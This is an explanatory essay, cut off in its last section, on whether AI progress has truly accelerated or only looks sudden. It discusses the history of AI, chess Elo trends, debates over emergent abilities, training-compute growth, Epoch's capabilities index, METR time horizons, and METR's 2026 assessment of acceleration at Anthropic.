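# Why AI progress can look like a sudden jump, and how that impression shapes hype

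## The impression of a sudden jump and the record behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do work otherwise requiring human thought. The field is seventy years old, and for most of that time it had little effect on ordinary life. Then, within a few years, programs appeared that can hold a conversation, write software and help prove mathematical theorems. From a distance, this looks like a sudden jump. Investors, companies and governments now base their plans partly on that impression, so it matters whether the historical record supports it.

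*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, describes the usual account of AI progress as "a long preamble followed by a revolution beginning around 2012". Popular commentary tends to place the jump later. In an issue of his AI business newsletter, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) begins with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He writes that one chatbot surprised the world then, and that four years later there are models that help prove theorems and find flaws in software faster than people can.

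The number of new products adds to the effect. Amar Ujala, a Hindi-language daily, counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026, twelve of them between 7 October and 18 November (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). But the number of releases is a poor guide to progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with a hypothetical ranking. If a company holds back a very strong model and releases it all at once, the top of the ranking moves up by one place, but if it releases the same improvement in a hundred small steps, the ranking seems to show an unprecedented burst of progress.

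### A short chronology

The name of the field is a year older than the field. According to Hindustan Times' *Did you know the term 'Artificial Intelligence' was coined 71 years ago?*, John McCarthy coined it in a proposal of 31 August 1955, which he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They asked for two months and ten people at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and they wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. The main events since then are these:

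- 1956: At the Dartmouth workshop Allen Newell and Herbert Simon present the Logic Theorist, a program that eventually proves 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic.
- 1957 to the early 1970s: Researchers write symbolic programs, which manipulate words and symbols by hand-written rules; among them is ELIZA (1966), the first chatbot.
- 1974 to 1980: Governments cut funding in the first "AI winter".
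- 1980s: Companies buy expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to one narrow subject.
- 1987: The market for specialised AI computers collapses, and a second winter begins.
- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue defeats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.
- 2005: Driverless cars finish a desert course in a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had set.
- 2011: IBM's Watson wins the television quiz *Jeopardy!*
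- 2012: Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, comes to dominate the ImageNet contest in image recognition.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind most later language models.
- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, a large language model, that is, a network that has learned from vast quantities of text to produce text of its own.
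- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which gains over 100 million users in two months.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, Google completes its Gemini 4 family and OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, all within ten days, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Conversation and theorem proving, two of the feats that now seem new, date back in rudimentary form to the field's first decade. Progress also continued during the quieter years. The University of New Hampshire's teaching notes, *lecture 27 history*, label 1989 to 2011 as the second AI winter, but list within that period a backgammon program, Deep Blue, NASA's Remote Agent, two driverless-car contests, the complete solution of checkers and Watson. Other accounts end the same winter around 2000.

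### Terms for describing a jump

A claim that AI progress has jumped compares recent progress with the rate of progress in an earlier period, called the baseline. Two people judging the same 2026 system will compare it with very different rates if one uses 1956 to 2011 as the baseline and the other uses 2012 to 2022.

The choice of scale on a chart matters as much. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for twenty years, reaching 1,024 after ten years and 1,048,576 after twenty. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts. If the final value is one metre high, the ten-year value is about a millimetre high, so the curve looks flat for well over half its length before it rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so every doubling adds the same height and the same growth appears as a straight line, with the ten-year value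 exactly halfway up.

A growing quantity's doubling time is the time it takes to double. If the quantity starts at N₀ and has a constant doubling time T, its value after a time t is N₀ × 2^(t/T). The base-2 logarithm of that value is log₂ N₀ + t/T, so the quantity follows a straight line with slope 1/T on a logarithmic chart, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. The line is straight even if the same numbers look dramatic on a linear chart.

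In everyday speech, "leap" can refer to two different events. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, such as when the doubling time falls from twelve months to six and stays there. A discontinuity is a single advance well above the previous trend, and its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to get there. For example, if the old doubling time was one year and a new system comes out at eight times the trend's value for that date, it is three doublings ahead, which is a discontinuity of three years. Growth can then continue at the old rate, in which case there was a jump but no trend break. A trend break can also happen without a jump, when many small advances start to follow each other more quickly.

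All this requires a quantity to plot, and for AI it is hard to find one. Researchers mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. Benchmarks rank systems fairly well, but they are much less good at measuring how far apart two systems are. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the example of two pupils who get six and four out of ten in a maths test. The first is probably better at maths, but nobody would call her 50% better. A score of zero also seldom means complete inability, and a score near 100% cannot rise much further even if the systems go on improving. The essay argues that a good scale would be one on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature, but it finds no such scale for AI.

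A capabilities index goes some way beyond the single benchmark by combining many of them into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, resembles a modern IQ test in its mathematics. It assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark, α_b a number for how sharply the benchmark separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones, and σ an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Take α_b as 1. A model that scores 88% then lies two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% lies one unit below it, so they are three units apart. With enough models and enough overlapping benchmarks, a computer can run the calculation backwards and find the capabilities and difficulties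 that best fit all the scores at once.

The unit and zero point of such an index are conventions. Epoch first scored GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 2.7 and later at 150 because it had changed the scale. Scores also don't carry over from one index to another. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 with a score of 65, but that score is on a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The spacing between models on the ECI also depends in part on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose, and other curves can fit the scores just as well.

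METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a measure that is easier to picture, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Charts of time horizons curve steeply upward, while charts of the ECI rise gently in a nearly straight line, so a reader who sees only one of them will form a definite and possibly mistaken idea of the pace.

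*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the two are essentially the same chart with different vertical axes. The time horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of the model's total score on METR's tasks, so when the score rises steadily, the hours rise ever more steeply. Anyone who treats hours as the natural unit of ability has to accept the odd conclusion that the step between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, was a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Another online essay, *AI in 2025*, compares the three measures its author distrusts least and finds three different shapes. The ECI rises in a straight line, a set of software tasks shows exponential improvement, and ADeLe shows growth that was at least exponential before slowing to what might be a straight line.

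Hype is public expectation of a technology that exceeds what the evidence supports. What people expect differs from boom to boom. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed old AI forecasts, concluded that the hype of the early 1980s seems to have been more about commercially useful expert systems than about machines with human-level intelligence. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI after disappointed expectations. The term dates from 1984, in the middle of a boom, when it was the topic of a panel at an AI conference.

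### Three questions in one

Arguments about the jump often mix up three questions that need separate answers: whether progress was fast, whether it sped up, and whether people perceive its pace correctly.

Progress is fast when much changes in a given period, which can happen even at a constant growth rate. In the example of yearly doubling, the rate never changes, yet the last year adds more than the previous nineteen combined. On its three measures, *AI in 2025* finds the progress of that single year as fast as the whole earlier era of language models, though its author is not convinced by the numbers alone. Even if the finding is correct, it does not show whether the doubling time had shortened.

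To show that progress became faster, one has to compare the rates in two periods using the same measure, in comparable units. This is hard in AI because benchmark designers choose tasks that can distinguish current and near-future models, and a test that suits the systems of 2026 would have given every system of 1990 a zero. Franco and colleagues ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. If the acceleration came from spending, results would still have improved faster. But it would presumably last only as long as spending kept growing, whereas a better method stays available after the money stops.

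Evidence about how people perceive the pace of AI progress has to come from those people. Somebody who read about Deep Blue in 1997 and next paid attention to AI when they tried ChatGPT in 2022 will naturally feel a jump, whatever happened in between. People who see only small differences from one product to the next might also miss a real break in the trend. So whether progress feels sudden is only weak evidence of whether the trend broke.

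### Three explanations and what they predict

The competing explanations of the impression can each be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for the next few years, so the disagreement matters.

One explanation is that progress is steady and only looks sudden. On this view, AI has long improved by a roughly constant multiple each year. The early doublings brought little that an outsider could notice, while the recent ones, though no faster, made the systems useful to millions of people. If that is right, the doubling time will not shrink, and the line on the logarithmic chart should stay straight. Each year will still add more in absolute terms than the year before, and people will go on being surprised.

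Others hold that progress really has sped up recently, whether because of larger budgets, new training methods or the use of AI systems in AI research. They expect doubling times to stay shorter than in the older trend, and perhaps to shorten again. If they are right, forecasts that extend that trend will be too low, by a margin that widens every year.

The remaining explanation is the optimism that has come with every AI boom. Earlier generations also saw striking demonstrations, expected far more to follow soon, and were disappointed. The present sense of a leap may come more from that habit than from the rate of progress. People who hold this view expect test results to improve faster than performance in real use, and expectations to rise faster than both. They also expect investors to lose patience eventually and funding to shrink, perhaps as far as another AI winter, even if the systems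 keep improving.

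## The case that steady progress only looks sudden

People who believe that AI has improved at a steady rate agree that the last few years felt like a leap, but they think constant growth would have felt that way anyway. Part of their argument is arithmetic and holds for anything that keeps doubling. The rest concerns how people measure and use AI, where the evidence is more mixed.

### Doubling on a linear scale

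Whatever the doubling time, each doubling adds slightly more than all the growth before it, as in the example of yearly doubling. A quantity that starts at 1 has grown by 2^n − 1 after n doublings, and the next doubling adds 2^n.

Suppose that some measure of AI had doubled every two years for the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop. After 35 doublings, it would be about 34 billion times its starting value. Ten years ago, five doublings earlier, it would have been 1/32 of today's value, or about 3%. On a linear chart one metre high, the first sixty years would fit in the bottom three centimetres, and the last two years would fill the top half.

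Somebody who looks at this chart will probably date the start of the revolution to about ten years ago. If they had drawn it ten years earlier, with that year's value at the top, the curve would have had the same shape and the revolution would have seemed to start a decade sooner. The bend always looks recent because the curve's height a given number of years ago, as a share of its current height, depends only on the doubling time, not on the date.

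So a steep recent rise on a linear chart isn't evidence that the rate of progress has changed. But the chart can't fully explain why the present seems special, because people in 1976 and 1996 would have had the same reason to be impressed, and most of them took little notice of AI. Nobody has a seventy-year measure of AI in general to plot, and the best long record covers only chess.

### Passing a fixed human standard

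In his essay *Horses* (December 2025), Anthropic researcher Andy Jones uses engines and chess computers to argue that steady progress can look sudden. Engines improved gradually for generations, but the horses they replaced disappeared within a few decades. Chess computers, he writes, gained about 50 rating points a year, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% of them ten years later.

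The ratings in question are Elo ratings, which chess players calculate from the results of games. A player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For an expected score of 90%, 10^(−D/400) has to equal 1/9, so D is 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. To fall from 90% to 10%, the human must go from 382 points ahead to 382 points behind, a swing of about 763. At 50 points a year that takes 15 years. Ten years bring only 500 points, enough to take the human from 250 ahead to 250 behind, or from about 81% to 19%. Jones's version is too dramatic by half, but even 15 years is short in a field that is seventy years old.

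The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another on standard computers. Its top year-end rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,586 in 2023, an average of 50 points a year, which matches Jones's figure. The table uses the Elo formula to compare three human players with the association's top program in five different years.

| Human player | Rating | 1984 | 1990 | 2000 | 2006 | 2010 |
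|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1,500 | 32% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Typical grandmaster | 2,520 | 99% | 90% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Kasparov at his peak | 2,851 | over 99% | 98% | 80% | 43% | 10% |

The grandmaster's fall from 90% to 10% took 16 years, close to what the formula predicts, but it began around 1990. Jones's dates roughly fit only Kasparov, the highest-rated player of that time. Even for him they are doubtful, because the Swedish list did not include the strongest machine, Deep Blue. This supercomputer, which had 256 specialised chess chips, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 but won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½ (Internet Chess Club, 2025). The best machine therefore beat the best human three years before the date when, according to Jones, grandmasters were winning 90% of their games against computers.

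Progress was also less even than the average suggests. The top rating rose by about 61 points a year until 2010 and by about 28 a year after that. Still, there were few real leaps. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds no single advance between 1984 and 2018 that was worth ten years or more of earlier progress. It does note one worth four years, in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points. Part of that leap came from the test conditions, because the association had introduced much faster computers just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other charts of the chess record do not independently confirm this one. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) relies on the same Swedish list, and its compilers copied the values up to 2019 by hand from a video.

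In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared advancing computers to water slowly flooding a landscape of human skills, with the lowlands going under first. Such steady progress would look even more sudden if all humans lay close together on the scale of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that people put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of that scale, although the two are almost at the same point among all possible minds. If he is right, a steadily improving AI would spend a long time below both and then pass them in quick succession.

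In chess, however, the human range was wide. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2,882. Programs took about 49 years to cross that range, from 1957 to 2006, though the starting date is shaky because it comes from a chart in Moravec's book *Robot* for which AI Impacts could find no source. Yudkowsky could reply that beginners lack practice rather than intelligence, so chess reveals little about the range of human minds, but then chess does not support his view either. It does support the more modest claim that, for any one player, a steadily improving program goes from easy opponent to nearly unbeatable in about fifteen years, and the public was watching only one player.

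### Scores that count only whole answers

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of abilities that were absent from smaller language models but present in larger ones, and calls them emergent. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach a certain size and then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply on the same task at 68 billion.

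*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traces sudden jumps in measured ability to how tests are scored. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces one at a time, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p^L, which can stay near zero for a long time as p rises slowly, and then rise sharply.

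The same holds for tasks with many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a single mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p has probability s of completing a task of ln s / ln p steps. The table shows six imaginary models whose accuracy per step rises smoothly.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
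|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% | 2 steps |
| 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 85% | 4% | 4 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |

The final improvement in the left-hand column, from 95% to 99%, is the smallest, but anyone who saw only the middle column would dismiss the first three models and call the last one a breakthrough. Another half a point, to 99.5%, would double the length in the right-hand column to 138 steps.

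Real models don't follow this formula. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and found that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn but completed fewer than half its tasks without error by the fifteenth. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have completed 86% of them. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this weakness. When the researchers asked for many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four without such reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100. An improvement of that size from one new method is hard to describe as a smooth rise in p.

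Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on answers from GPT-3 models. When they rescored the same answers to arithmetic problems to give partial credit for nearly correct numbers, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the original scoring. Those models had seemed incapable only because the test had too few questions to detect a success rate of, say, one in a thousand. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models do perform better but that there is no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

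Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching can hide gradual gains. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only chooses among given answers. Schaeffer and colleagues consider multiple choice another all-or-nothing metric, because the model scores only when it ranks the right option highest.

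Later experiments have found some abrupt changes that remain under a different metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved as it fell further. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the probability that a model gave to the right answer. A second continuous measure began to improve before the threshold, though the researchers doubt that this reflected real progress on the task. Even if the threshold is real, it is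 closer to the start of gradual improvement than to a sudden jump.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) partly supports both sides. At each size, the researchers trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the models at many sizes split into one cluster that learned a general method and another that failed, and the two clusters remained under a continuous measure. But once the networks were large enough to learn the method, the share of successful models rose gradually with size. A series with one model at each size can therefore show a sudden jump, while the average over many such series rises smoothly. Companies can rarely afford to train a large model many times, so the public sees something closer to a single series.

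Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters during training. The probability of the right answer to a simple pattern task stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next, when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version from before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical example, a retrieval problem that no transformer can solve with fewer than a certain number of layers.

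All-or-nothing scoring thus explains many of the jumps on the 2022 list, but probably not all of them, and it is hard to tell how many. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) requires evidence of a new mechanism inside the model before calling an ability emergent, and notes that nobody has yet looked for one behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

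### ChatGPT as a public release

Users have thresholds too. Suppose each person starts using a chatbot once it is good enough for them, and most people have similar standards. Steady improvement will then attract hardly anyone for years, followed by nearly everyone at once. Making the product cheaper or easier to use can have the same effect, even if the model doesn't improve.

ChatGPT fits this description fairly well. Wei and colleagues published their list in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT launched. It already included arithmetic, exam questions, written instructions and step-by-step reasoning, and some of the results came from GPT-3, which was then two years old. But people mostly used such models through programming interfaces, and often had to put worked examples before their question. OpenAI trained a later model from the GPT-3 family further for conversation and put it on a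 free website. On the steady view, the 100 million people who used it in the first two months were discovering abilities that had built up over several years.

It is hard to separate the effect of the extra training from that of the website. A model that can follow a conversation is more capable, as well as more convenient, than one that needs worked examples. Some of the methods were also quite new. In one experiment on Wei and colleagues' list, training on written instructions harmed the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

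ChatGPT's release also explains only the surprise of 2022. The models behind it could not do the long software tasks or the theorem proving of 2026, so those abilities came from later progress, not from easier access to existing models. The argument about ChatGPT doesn't show whether that progress was faster than before.

### What a smooth curve can hide

The steady view is weakest when it assumes that smooth gains on a metric mean smooth gains in usefulness. Somebody who asks a model to add two numbers has no use for an answer with one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for that person, and a jump in the score is a jump in usefulness. Likewise, a business that needs all twenty steps of a task done correctly could do nothing with a model that gets 85% of steps right, but could hand most of the work to one that gets 99% right. Tracking the gradual gains might have helped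 the business anticipate the change, but would not have made it any smaller.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out that researchers can predict a model's training loss well from its scale, but its particular abilities remain much harder to predict.

The choice of metric can also hide a jump. Training loss is an average over many kinds of text. If a model learns thousands of skills abruptly but at different times, the average can still fall smoothly, as it does in the language models that Baherwani and colleagues studied. On Zhao and colleagues' addition task, the average score similarly rose gradually even though the most common result jumped from failure to success.

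Logarithmic charts make jumps look small. On a chart of 35 doublings over seventy years, a sudden eightfold advance would equal six years of progress but take up less than a tenth of the height, so a reader could easily miss it.

Changing the vertical axis can straighten a rising curve, as with time horizons and the ECI. Anyone who calls AI progress steady therefore has to name a unit, justify it by something other than the straight line it produces, and show that progress in that unit continued at the same rate before and after 2022. Chess ratings meet the first two conditions, because they are calculated from game results and players used them before the Swedish list began. General-purpose AI has no record as long, so the argument over whether its pace has changed relies on much shorter series.

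## The case that AI progress has really sped up

Outside chess, the longest numerical record of AI is of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers can estimate it in the same unit for systems from the 1950s to today, and its growth clearly sped up. Training compute is an input to AI systems rather than a measure of their ability, and measures of ability cover only the last few years. Several of these started rising faster in 2024, and a disputed one sped up again in late 2025.

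### Training compute since the 1950s

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 well-known systems. Where a publication described the network and its training data in enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an estimate of how much of that speed the developers used. Then they fitted straight lines to the results on a logarithmic chart.

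Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as computer chips improved. After that, it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the old rate multiplies compute by 64 and the new one by about a million. From late 2015 onward, there was also a separate group of very large models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. At a doubling time of six months, that is a jump equal to roughly two to three years of growth. Compute in this group then doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

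In a 2024 update, Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, estimated the growth since 2010 at four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. The faster trend had therefore lasted well over a decade.

The evidence for the early decades is thin, because few of the 123 systems predate 2010 and the researchers chose them for their fame. Still, the difference between 20 months and six is probably too large to be an accident of selection. It is the clearest change in trend in the field's seventy years, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmark.

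The growth of compute accelerated around 2010. This helps to explain why the field achieved more in the following fifteen years than in the fifty before, but the compute trend shows no sign of a second acceleration around the launch of ChatGPT or later. Compute is also only an input to AI progress, so if each doubling brought less ability than the one before, compute could grow faster while ability kept improving at the old pace.

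Much of the faster growth came from larger budgets. If chips had kept improving at the old rate, they would have contributed a factor of 64 in ten years. Developers would have had to find the remaining factor of about 16,000 elsewhere, mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer. At that rate, a training run that cost a million dollars at the start would cost about 16 billion at the end. This trend break is real, but it is at least partly what Franco and colleagues call a change in budget, and budgets cannot keep growing that fast for many more decades.

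### The break of 2024

Epoch's capabilities index, the ECI, measures ability more directly but goes back only to GPT-3.5, from March 2022. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch dates the speedup in the best score to April 2024. After that, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

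Since that speedup, the rate of progress on this index has hardly changed. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 (August 2025), a gain of about 16 points a year.

A line with a bend in it always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. But a curve that merely follows the noise in old scores will predict new ones badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they predict scores that were not used to fit them. The researchers tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on scores from the next six months. Then they added the next model,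 refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out.

They ran the test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as steeply. On this evidence, there was both a discontinuity and a trend break in 2024.

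The result also held when Epoch changed which models it counted and how it spread their scores over time. One of these changes avoids the problem with counting releases, where a company appears to progress faster just because it releases models more often.

But several other rising curves did nearly as well. The data therefore can't show whether progress sped up once, to a new steady rate, or is still speeding up, and the two lead to very different forecasts for 2028. It also isn't certain that reasoning models caused the break. Epoch's earlier analysis dated the break to April 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. The date is hard to estimate from so few models, and Epoch notes that other changes came at about the same time. Developers let models use much more compute while answering, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which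 a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one.

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. The three measures that sped up consist largely of such tasks. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training may have done little to improve performance under those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be easy to miss. But it is the only one of the four that does not measure what the companies were working hardest to improve, so the speed-up may be narrower than the ECI suggests.

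The ECI and the time horizon should also not count as two independent confirmations. As the comparison of their vertical axes suggested, they are close to being the same chart in different units. If benchmark designers had begun to favour tasks that suited the new training methods, both measures would have started rising faster at the same time.

### Time horizons

One advantage of the time horizon over the ECI is that it goes back to 2019. No single benchmark is both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for current models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this by combining three sets of tasks and rating each task by how long it takes a human expert. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the original collection had 170 tasks: 66 single steps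 that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven research problems that take at least eight hours.

METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t)),

where t is the time a human needs for the task, σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

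METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those values imply a β of about 0.4, meaning the odds of success fell by a third each time the task length doubled. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so someone who needed reliable work would have noticed little progress.

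METR originally found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. It suspected even then that the pace had quickened in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that only six models supported the idea. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised measurement with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. The doubling times from that revision, with the original estimate for comparison, correspond to these rates of growth:

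| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019, revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

The later the starting date, the shorter the doubling time, as one would expect if progress had sped up. The series since 2019 includes the fast recent years, so it understates the contrast between earlier and recent progress. But a short series with few models can easily produce an extreme value, and later estimates were less extreme. Britain's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, the forecasting group AI Futures found 4 to 4.5 months for METR's series, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. Still, doubling every four months multiplies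 the horizon by 64 over two years, compared with about 11 for doubling every seven months.

Estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. In that January note, a METR researcher reports having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But if the horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of two equals only four months of progress. The gap between 64 and 11 is nearly a factor of six, so errors of the usual size in single models probably can't explain the whole change of pace.

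An error that favours newer models over older ones would be more serious. METR drew its 97 software tasks from a larger collection, and Transformer reports that about 34% of the tasks in that collection have public solutions, which newer models may have seen in training. This would exaggerate the speed-up only if it helped models released since 2024 more than earlier ones, which is plausible but unproven. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. With the same method, METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

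The measure fails altogether once models can complete most of its longest tasks. To find the task length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks on either side of that length. For such capable models, it lies at or beyond the end of the collection, so the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. Opus 4.5 had already come close to this limit. Its margin of error ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and METR thought the upper end was probably noise.

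METR now considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it reported only that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The estimates therefore support a speed-up around 2024 but cannot show whether progress has sped up again since spring 2026.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

To look for a more recent change, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The staff saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, estimates of how much more efficient the training methods had become, and spending on AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They also held about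 15 interviews, according to the extracts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express quotes the finding that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025 (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

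METR also gives a wider range, about 1.3 to 3, for how much faster Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks compared with March 2024 to October 2025. This range is the team's judgement and allows for the possibility that the index is misleading, while the confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index's slope. Most of the team settled on about two, though some disagreed.

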